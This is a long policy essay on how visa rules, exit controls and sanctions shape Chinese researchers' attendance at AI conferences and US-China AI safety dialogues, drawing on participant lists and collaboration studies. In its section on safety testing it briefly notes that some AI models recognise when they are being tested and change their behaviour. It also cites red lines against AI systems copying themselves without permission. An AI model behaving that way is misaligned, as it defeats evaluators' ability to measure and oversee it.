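NeurIPS has no site in China in 2026, but its satellite sites are far larger than the 2025 one in Mexico City. NeurIPS (2026) assigned 48 workshops to the main site in Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta, so more than half are at satellite sites, compared with 8 of 63 the year before. An author in Beijing can choose which of the three countries to apply to for a visa. But all three sites are in the United States or allied countries, so the choice does little to help anyone whose employer follows the Chinese government's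 advice on travel to such countries.

Atlanta may be the most useful of the three for Chinese researchers who already live in the United States, because they can present there without having to leave the country and seek re-entry. Canada and Mexico are also fairly practical for this group, because American rules generally let people with expired visas but valid status return without a new visa after visiting either country for up to 30 days. People whose visas the State Department has revoked can't use that rule.

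Places at a popular site can still run out. NeurIPS said it would then assign posters by a random process that takes "necessity and preference" into account. It didn't explain how it would weigh the needs of presenters who can't get an American visa against the preferences of those who would rather go to Paris.

### When an author can't get a visa

For a student looking for a first job, publishing the paper usually matters more than attending the conference, and conferences differ a lot in whether they allow publication without attendance. ICML (2026), another of the largest machine learning conferences, did not require attendance for publication at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and one virtual registration per paper was enough.

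IJCAI was much stricter for its August meeting in Bremen. It required papers to be presented in person to appear in the published proceedings, which it finalised only after the conference. The Chinese authors whom the German consulate in Guangzhou reportedly turned away could therefore have lost a publication as well as a trip, unless a co-author could go. Conferences presumably impose such rules because some authors would otherwise skip the meeting and still get the publication. But an exception for visa refusals would not open much of a loophole, because they are easy to document.

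ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, handles authors' absences case by case. Its *FAQs* (2026) tell authors who can't attend to explain why to the general chairs, with evidence, and the steering committee then decides what to do. The organisers added this answer on 4 August and said in it that authors should have read another answer some months earlier.

Some conferences allow a substitute presenter. IJCAI (2024) let authors name a proxy, provided the proxy had registered. The paper can then still be published, but the proxy probably can't answer detailed questions about the experiments, and the author misses the chance to meet other researchers in person. NeurIPS doesn't allow changes of presenter in 2026, so its authors have to consider visas before they know which paper will be accepted.

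Invitation letters come with a financial risk. NeurIPS and ICML issue them only after an author has registered, so the author pays first and depends on the refund rules if the visa fails. NeurIPS's *Registration Cancellation Policy* (2026) gives everyone a full refund until 4 November. After that, an author can switch to a virtual ticket and recover the difference in price if two conditions hold:

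- the author applied for the visa by 20 October
- the consulate refused it or has not replied

The second condition is sensible because it protects people whose visa applications are still in administrative processing. The first is harder to meet because authors had less than four weeks after the September decisions to register, obtain the letter and apply.

ICML's *Registration Cancellation Policy* (2025) had a similar provision, but only for people who had applied for a visa before 24 April, a week before the conference told authors whether it had accepted their papers. To qualify, authors had to buy a ticket and apply for a visa without knowing whether they would present. IJCAI's *General Disclaimer* (2025) was stricter and offered no refund to people who cancelled after 15 July or did not attend in person.

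ICML's publication rule doesn't help authors attend, but it is the simplest of these measures and probably the most valuable, because it protects their careers without requiring anyone to judge why they were absent.

### Senator Sanders's panel

The best-known recent example of remote attendance by Chinese AI experts was a political event, a discussion of AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. The panel included Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two experts joined online from China: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

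Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that the livestreamed panel lasted about 75 minutes and that it was 7 a.m. for the two Chinese guests. There is no public indication that either man had applied for a US visa or been refused one, and few people would fly from Beijing to Washington for such a short event.

According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue wanted the two countries to look for "safe zones" of common interest. The main one was AI safety, in which their scientists could develop standards, technology and protocols together. He also proposed that they help poorer countries gain access to AI. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence yet of a way to keep superintelligence safe, and no reason to let AI systems make decisions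 about nuclear weapons. He said another statement of consensus would not be enough and asked for measures that governments could carry out.

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* presented the event as a break with the bipartisan view of AI as a race. Critics had objected before the event began. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* emphasised Tsinghua's party funding and the ministry behind Xue's committee. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States "set the global standard". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised the inclusion of Chinese scientists, and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

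Bernie Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too. He told reporters that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on safety, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). On 11 May, in his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he urged the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and draw up red lines for dangerous AI behaviour.

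Xue and Zeng did not need visas because they joined by video, but this did not address critics' objection to giving them a platform in Congress. That objection has some basis, because Xue advises the Chinese government and can't be treated as a purely independent voice. But the usual security reasons for screening a visitor hardly apply to a public video call in which nobody enters a laboratory.

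The event seems to have been acceptable in Beijing, since Xue's own institute, Tsinghua's I-AIIG, publicised it in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). But this is weak evidence that a company engineer could have joined. Xue and Zeng work on governance and often speak in public, while an employer that holds its engineers' passports is unlikely to want them on a livestream from the US Capitol.

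### What a video call loses

Zeng said he respectfully disagreed with Krueger about how a superintelligence might treat people. The moderator and four guests had only 75 minutes between them, so the two had little chance to work out why they disagreed. At a two-day meeting, they could have continued the discussion over dinner.

Several experiments suggest that such conversations are worth having in person, although none of them involved Chinese and American scientists. Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, asked pairs of people to invent new uses for everyday products. Pairs in the same room came up with more ideas than pairs on video. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with engineers at a telecoms company in five countries. But the video pairs were no worse at choosing the best idea from their list. If the same is true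 of safety dialogues, video calls may work well enough for settling the wording of a joint statement but poorly for coming up with new proposals.

In *Effects of four computer-mediated communications channels on trust development* (Bos, Olson and colleagues, 2002), groups of three played a game in which each player could gain by betraying the others. Groups on video eventually cooperated nearly as well as groups that met in person, but they took longer to do so, and their cooperation was more vulnerable to selfish behavior. This is worrying for rival countries, whose scientists have many reasons to suspect each other. An earlier experiment by Rocco (1998) is more encouraging. It found that trust broke down in groups that communicated electronically, but that an initial meeting in person could repair it. Most members of IDAIS have already met, so video calls between their meetings may work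 much better than a first call among strangers.

In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at short notice. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) found that people who had been due to attend became about 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with another participant. The organisers didn't replace the meeting with video calls, so the study measures the effect of not meeting at all. It doesn't show how much of that loss a good online conference would have prevented.

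Online conferences can reach many more people. NeurIPS grew from 13,000 participants in Vancouver in 2019 to 22,823 when it went fully online in 2020. But in 2025, when people could choose how to attend, fewer than a tenth of registrants chose the virtual ticket. Marion doubts that a crowd of 29,000 offers much more contact with new people than a video call. That may well be right for a giant poster hall, but the argument is much weaker for a meeting of twenty people at a country house.

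Time zones also limit what a remote dialogue can cover. In April, 9 a.m. in London is 4 p.m. in Beijing, which leaves about two hours of shared office time a day, so a two-day programme would take more than a week of calls. San Francisco and Beijing share no office hours, so one side has to work in the evening or early morning.

A meeting that most people attend in person while the Chinese guests join by video is probably worse for trust than one that everyone joins by video. The remote guests miss the coffee breaks, where the others may settle the difficult points without them.

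### What the law covers on a call

Export controls also apply to remote participants. Under US rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreigner, or showing it on a screen, can count as an export. The rules exempt published information, including what speakers present at a conference open to the interested public. A closed call with twenty invited guests does not qualify for that exemption. Most machine learning research is not controlled, but some technology for building hacking tools is, and a discussion of AI-enabled cyberattacks can come close to covering it.

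Joining a meeting remotely gives an engineer in Hangzhou no more protection from China's technology rules, or from an exit ban under Order 841, than attending one abroad. Secrecy law and the engineer's contract apply wherever the conversation takes place. The NeurIPS sanctions clause also applies to virtual attendance.

Organisers can reduce the risk by sending the questions and slides to both sides' employers beforehand. They also have to decide whether to record the call. A recording could protect a participant whose employer later accuses them of saying too much, but people will probably say less if they know they are being recorded.

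## Who attends, and what the absences cost

Reporters have described several Chinese AI specialists who could not travel, but individual cases don't show how common the problem is. Participant lists are better evidence because they give the name and employer of nearly everyone involved. Researchers can use them to check the common claim that senior Chinese academics still travel while engineers at leading Chinese companies do not.

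### The first Singapore meeting

Singapore's first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place two months after the first reports that Beijing was advising AI specialists against some foreign trips. Chinese guests did not need a visa. The resulting research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), names 113 contributors. The organisers' participant page, SCAI (2025), has 111 entries. The 113 contributors divide by employer roughly as follows.

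| Employer's home | Universities and research institutes | Companies | Non-profits and similar | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 13 | 18 | 1 | 43 |
| Singapore | 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 21 |
| China | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Elsewhere | 14 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 34 |

The American row includes four people from Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but headquartered in London, and four from charities that work in several countries. Without these eight people, the American total would be 35.

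Eight of the 15 people from China worked at Tsinghua University. The others came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The 15 weren't all senior, as one was an assistant researcher at Tsinghua, according to SCAI. Nobody came from a Chinese AI company, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had ten people on the list between them.

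The second gap in the table is the absence of the US federal government, which visas can't explain because Americans can enter Singapore freely. The only American official worked for New York City, while the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes all took part.

### Company staff at six meetings

The common summary fits the 2025 list well, but not the 2026 one. When the exchange met again in May 2026, the contributors named by the Singapore AI Safety Institute included one person each from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and Tian Tian of RealAI, a smaller company that works on AI security.

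The table below adds the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements, as IDAIS lists them. It leaves out London because Tsinghua IIIS names only four of the people who signed there.

| Meeting | Names | From Chinese employers | Universities and research institutes | Companies and investors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
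| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore, April 2025 | 113 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Singapore, May 2026 | 120 | 22 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

"Others" covers Concordia AI and a research academy under China's industry ministry, as well as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three of the IDAIS statements.

Chinese academics still take part in these meetings. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua went to London in April 2026, and Chinese professors appear on every participant list. Employees of four of China's largest technology companies also contributed in Singapore. Bloomberg reports that staff at some firms, including Alibaba, now need approval for foreign trips.

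That evidence has limits. All four companies have offices in Singapore, and the list doesn't give anyone's job or place of residence, so readers can't tell a Singapore-based policy manager from an engineer who flew in from Hangzhou. The meeting also took place about a week before Bloomberg's report, so it can't show what happened once officials had applied the approval rule for a few months. Nobody on the list came from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, three Chinese developers of leading open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download).

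The rise from no company staff to five probably has more to do with the agenda than with travel rules. The 2026 exchange added a second report, on managing the risks of AI agents, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute wanted it to draw on what developers do in practice, which gave the organisers a reason to invite companies. Every report from the period between the two meetings described exit rules getting tighter, so if those rules had been the main influence, attendance should have fallen.

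At the two IDAIS meetings in China, six of the 28 Chinese signatories came from companies or investment firms, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research. At the two in Europe, only one of 15 did: Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, who was also a professor at Tsinghua. Exit controls could produce this pattern, but both European meetings took place before anyone reported a general policy of keeping AI specialists at home. Distance could also explain it, even without government restrictions, because a busy chief executive will join a dialogue across town more readily than one in Venice.

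Engineers from American companies are rare at IDAIS too. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of a large American developer on the four lists of signatories. The series invites senior scientists, most of whom are professors, so travel rules affect engineers' attendance only if an organiser chooses to invite them.

### What the names leave out

Neither organiser has published a list of who was invited or who declined, so the record does not show whether an absent engineer was refused permission by an employer, had a deadline, or was never invited.

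The signatories of a statement also aren't always the people who attended the meeting. Tsinghua AIR reported that more than 20 experts came to the first IDAIS meeting and only some signed. (It dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, so 31 October, the date IDAIS gives, was probably when the statement came out.) Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but didn't sign its statement. Yoshua Bengio signed it, but he isn't among the prominent attendees IDAIS describes, so he may have signed without attending.

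Some names are missing for clerical reasons. The version of the IDAIS list used for the table omits Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, whom another version lists as signing in Venice. Zhang was there, so a reader relying on the shorter list might wrongly conclude that he had trouble travelling.

People can also sign statements without traveling. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, as founder of Z.ai, among the first supporters of an open appeal for limits on dangerous AI. His company's absence from the later meetings is therefore poor evidence that it has lost interest in safety.

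Organisers could fix much of this by reporting how many people they invited from each type of employer, how many came, and how many of those who stayed away blamed a visa, an employer or a government. For a meeting of 30, readers might be able to identify individuals from those numbers, but IDAIS could pool the figures from its five meetings.

### Visa-free entry and joint papers

The best attempt to measure how visas affect research concerns travel into China. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (Cai, Liu and Wang, 2025) used the fact that China dropped its visa requirement for different countries at different times. It compared 15 countries that gained visa-free entry between December 2023 and July 2024, most of them European, with 66 that hadn't. For each country, it measured the number of papers per month that researchers posted on the preprint server arXiv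 with co-authors in China, from July 2023 to November 2024.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes and ignores starting levels. If joint papers with France rose by 20 per cent and those with the comparison countries rose by 5 per cent, the estimated effect of the visa waiver would be roughly 15 per cent. Cai and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.134, which for large counts means about 14 per cent more joint papers, with a margin of error from about 4 to 25 per cent. The result held under several other statistical methods, and a separate check on biology preprints gave the same figure.

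There are good reasons not to apply that 14 per cent to the United States and China. The United States isn't one of the 15 countries. The effect was large for countries with weaker research systems but too small to distinguish from zero for those with strong ones. The data cover all fields on the server and don't separate out AI or AI safety. The typical country had only one joint paper in a typical month, and at counts that low the effect can't really be read as a percentage.

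The timing is odd as well. Joint papers rose significantly in the first month after a waiver, when hardly any team could have met, done the research and written it up. Some may have used a quick visit to finish a paper they had already started. Another possibility is that relations between the two countries had warmed, which would encourage joint work and also help a country get onto the visa-free list. The researchers found no sign that China chose countries for their scientific strength, but they do say that diplomatic relations influenced the choice. (One of the three works at an institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, the body that stopped funding travel to NeurIPS.)

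Even so, one secondary finding useful to conference organisers is that the waiver made less difference where researchers had already been in contact through academic conferences. This suggests that conferences and easy visas partly substitute for each other, so losing one matters more to people who don't have the other.

### Two research communities at one conference

Chinese and American researchers were working separately well before the recent restrictions. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, studied who cited whom in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers made up 34 per cent of their sample but received only 9 per cent of American citations. American papers made up 60 per cent and received 34 per cent of Chinese citations. Americans cited European papers more than Chinese ones, although the sample had six times as many Chinese papers.

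The sample is weak. Zhao and colleagues began with 9,460 papers and dropped 43 per cent because they couldn't find the authors' institutions in a database run by a Chinese company, which probably left Chinese papers over-represented. They then removed large corporate laboratories and every paper with authors in more than one region, including the joint work that most connects the two communities. That left 1,792 papers. Many of the citations also went to older papers from outside NeurIPS, written when China published much less, so 34 per cent is too high a benchmark.

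The gap is wide enough that some of it is probably real. Travel rules can't explain most of it, because nearly all of these authors were publishing at the same conference and could meet there for most of the decade. The researchers point to different interests. For example, tracking people across video cameras was a busy field in China, while many North Americans avoided it because they worried about surveillance. The researchers also report anecdotes of Chinese attendees eating and talking in separate groups, and of a professor who told students to skip talks by Chinese authors because the talks would be hard to follow or poor.

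A visa would not have helped with any of that, because other attendees may still walk past a researcher's poster even when the researcher is there to present it.

No one has repeated the citation study on recent papers, but other evidence suggests that the two communities have moved further apart. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and told The Wire China that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. She found research networks forming two clusters, one around each country. Her data come from the Web of Science, which covers journals better than the conferences and preprints where much AI research appears. The share of papers written jointly can also fall while their number holds steady, because China publishes much more than it used to. In 2025, authors in China led 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles from the Association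 for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, double the 2020 level.

The date of the peak helps a little to identify the causes of the decline. Papers published in 2020 mostly came from work begun in 2018 or 2019, before Proclamation 10043 and before the pandemic closed borders. The China Initiative began in 2018 and the US government added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, so fear of investigation and trade restrictions fit the start of the decline better than visa refusals do. Travel limits may well have deepened the decline afterwards.

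Researchers say that fear persists. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries and that people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university, whose research is all public, said everyone "tends to overreact". His department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

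### Attendance at American conferences

Other fields offer a rough comparison. Nature's *Scientists skip key US meetings* (2025) reported that attendance at several of the biggest American conferences had fallen in 2025 or would probably fall in 2026. The Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting drew 21,093 people from 73 countries in 2025, compared with 22,359 people from 88 countries the year before, a 6 per cent fall in attendance.

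Nature found that at least some researchers were avoiding the United States because of the Trump administration's policies, but called the reasons for the smaller declines complex. The neuroscience meeting had moved from Chicago to San Diego, and it opened a few days after a long federal government shutdown, which probably made it harder for federal scientists to plan travel. The drop in the number of countries can exaggerate the decline in attendance. Many countries send only one or two people, so 15 countries can disappear if a few dozen people stay home.

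These figures don't separate out Chinese scientists, and attendance at AI conferences can move in the opposite direction. NeurIPS was still growing quickly when it met in San Diego a few weeks later, under the same visa rules. When interest in a subject is rising that fast, total attendance can reach a record even if hundreds of people from one country can't get in.

### Telling the causes apart

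Each possible cause of absence should keep different people away. Visa problems depend on a person's passport and the host country, and disappear if the meeting moves somewhere that person can enter without a visa. A shortage of money is more likely to keep students away than professors, wherever the meeting is. Sanctions depend on a person's employer and apply to online meetings too. Poor English and different interests remain barriers even when everyone attends.

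By that test, entry visas didn't keep Chinese company staff out of Singapore in 2025, and travel rules of any kind explain little of the citation gap. The fall in joint papers seems to have several causes, of which fear of investigation was probably the largest at first. NeurIPS in 2026 is nearly useless as a test because the sanctions dispute, the loss of Chinese funding and the move to Sydney all came in the same year.

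Conference records would allow a better test. The machine learning conference ICLR met in Vienna, where Chinese citizens need a visa, and the next year in Singapore, where they don't. The organisers know which authors in China had papers accepted each year and could work out what share of them collected a badge. If the share rose sharply in Singapore for university authors but not for company authors, the obstacle would probably be entry visas for university authors and exit permission for company authors. The shorter flight to Singapore would confound the result slightly, so authors in Japan or Korea, who could travel to both cities without a visa, would make a good comparison group.

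### Whether absences make AI less safe

The people who build and test Chinese models are absent most often, at least from meetings abroad. The argument that their absence harms safety is based on what they know that professors don't.

Testing is one example. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that results can depend heavily on how evaluators set up a system, including the tools they give it and how they try to elicit its abilities. Some models now also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each measure how often the same model can break into a practice network. One reports 5 per cent and the other 40 per cent, because the second let the model try again after each failure. Their papers may not mention this difference, but two engineers comparing notes could find it quickly. Without that conversation, officials in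 the two countries might plan around different estimates of the same danger.

Engineers also have to carry out what the scientists recommend. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces, calls for developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data and to check whether filtering works "at production scale". It describes filtering as one of the few defences that might work once a model is public. A professor can test a filter on a small model, but only someone at a company that trains large ones can say what it removes by accident, what it costs and whether the managers would accept it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all release open-weight models, but none of them appears on the 2026 Singapore list.

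International contact can also change domestic priorities. In a history of China's AI safety association, Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits prominent Chinese scientists' appearances in international forums and publications, such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with making AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. The statement required no travel, so the history is stronger evidence for the value of engagement in general than for travel specifically.

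One reply is that the dialogues still produce agreements. There have been five IDAIS statements and two Singapore agendas, and the newer ones are more concrete. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists listed things AI systems must never do, such as copying themselves without permission. The London text two years later covers thresholds for testing before release, identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If the absence of company engineers were ruining the discussions, the statements would probably have become vaguer by now.

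That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the dialogues have failed, but a weaker one to the worry about engineers, because it is easy to sign a statement that someone else will have to carry out. Chinese officials reacted with enthusiasm to the Beijing red lines, according to IDAIS. The scientists also met company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and those meetings may have done more than the signatures. They happened because the foreign participants came to China, which is one way around the exit problem. But an hour's meeting between an executive and a Nobel laureate is not the same as a day of technical work between two test teams.

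Others reply that papers and models cross borders anyway, which is largely right for published methods. The Wire China quotes Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have changed practices across the industry. Western engineers learned from them mostly by reading the reports and downloading the models. Rao nonetheless thinks it would be a "massive loss" if researchers stopped exchanging ideas across borders. The citation study gives some reason to agree, since people with free access to each other's papers often didn't cite them. Researchers also tend to leave failures out of their papers, and in safety work a list of failed defences would save other laboratories months.

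Norms spread even less reliably through papers. Duke University withdrew surveillance videos of its students because the researchers who filmed them hadn't asked for consent, but Zhao and colleagues found that researchers in China kept using the videos. Zhao and colleagues couldn't say whether the American arguments would have persuaded these researchers, because no one had presented the arguments to them. No one based in Asia helped write the first draft of NeurIPS's code of ethics either.

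The hardest objection to answer is that some restrictions protect knowledge that should stay secret. An engineer who explains how a safety test works may reveal what the model can do and how the company achieved it. If this helps the listener's laboratory catch up faster, both sides have less time to make their systems safe.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that competitors can share much safety research with little harm to their own interests, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison works for incident reports and agreed thresholds of unacceptable risk, but it is less convincing for AI agents. The same document describes doubts about agents' reliability as a main obstacle to selling them, and progress on the problem as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A company that teaches a rival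 how to make agents reliable therefore helps that rival build a better product. Tests of hacking ability are even riskier to share, because a good test is partly a set of instructions for hacking.

Like the security warnings, this argument supports limits on what people say better than limits on who may travel. Travel limits are easier to enforce, though, because an employer can enforce them and nobody can police a conversation over dinner. A government that thinks a single leaked idea could set it back months will find that persuasive. But people who change jobs also take secrets with them, far more than a visitor could pass on in two days. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every person who made the opposite journey.

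Supporters of the dialogues often cite the Cold War as a precedent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash Conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a physicist who advised a minister could reach the people in charge. Companies make many of the decisions about AI, and a professor may have no influence over what they release.

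The absences probably do real but narrow harm. Professors have kept agreeing on principles without many engineers in the room. The absences hinder the practical work that follows, such as comparing tests, trying out filters and admitting what failed, which involves perhaps a few dozen people at a handful of companies. No one has traced an accident or a missed safeguard to an absence from a meeting, or a safeguard in use today to a conversation at one. Evidence of the latter would be more useful for the organisers to document.
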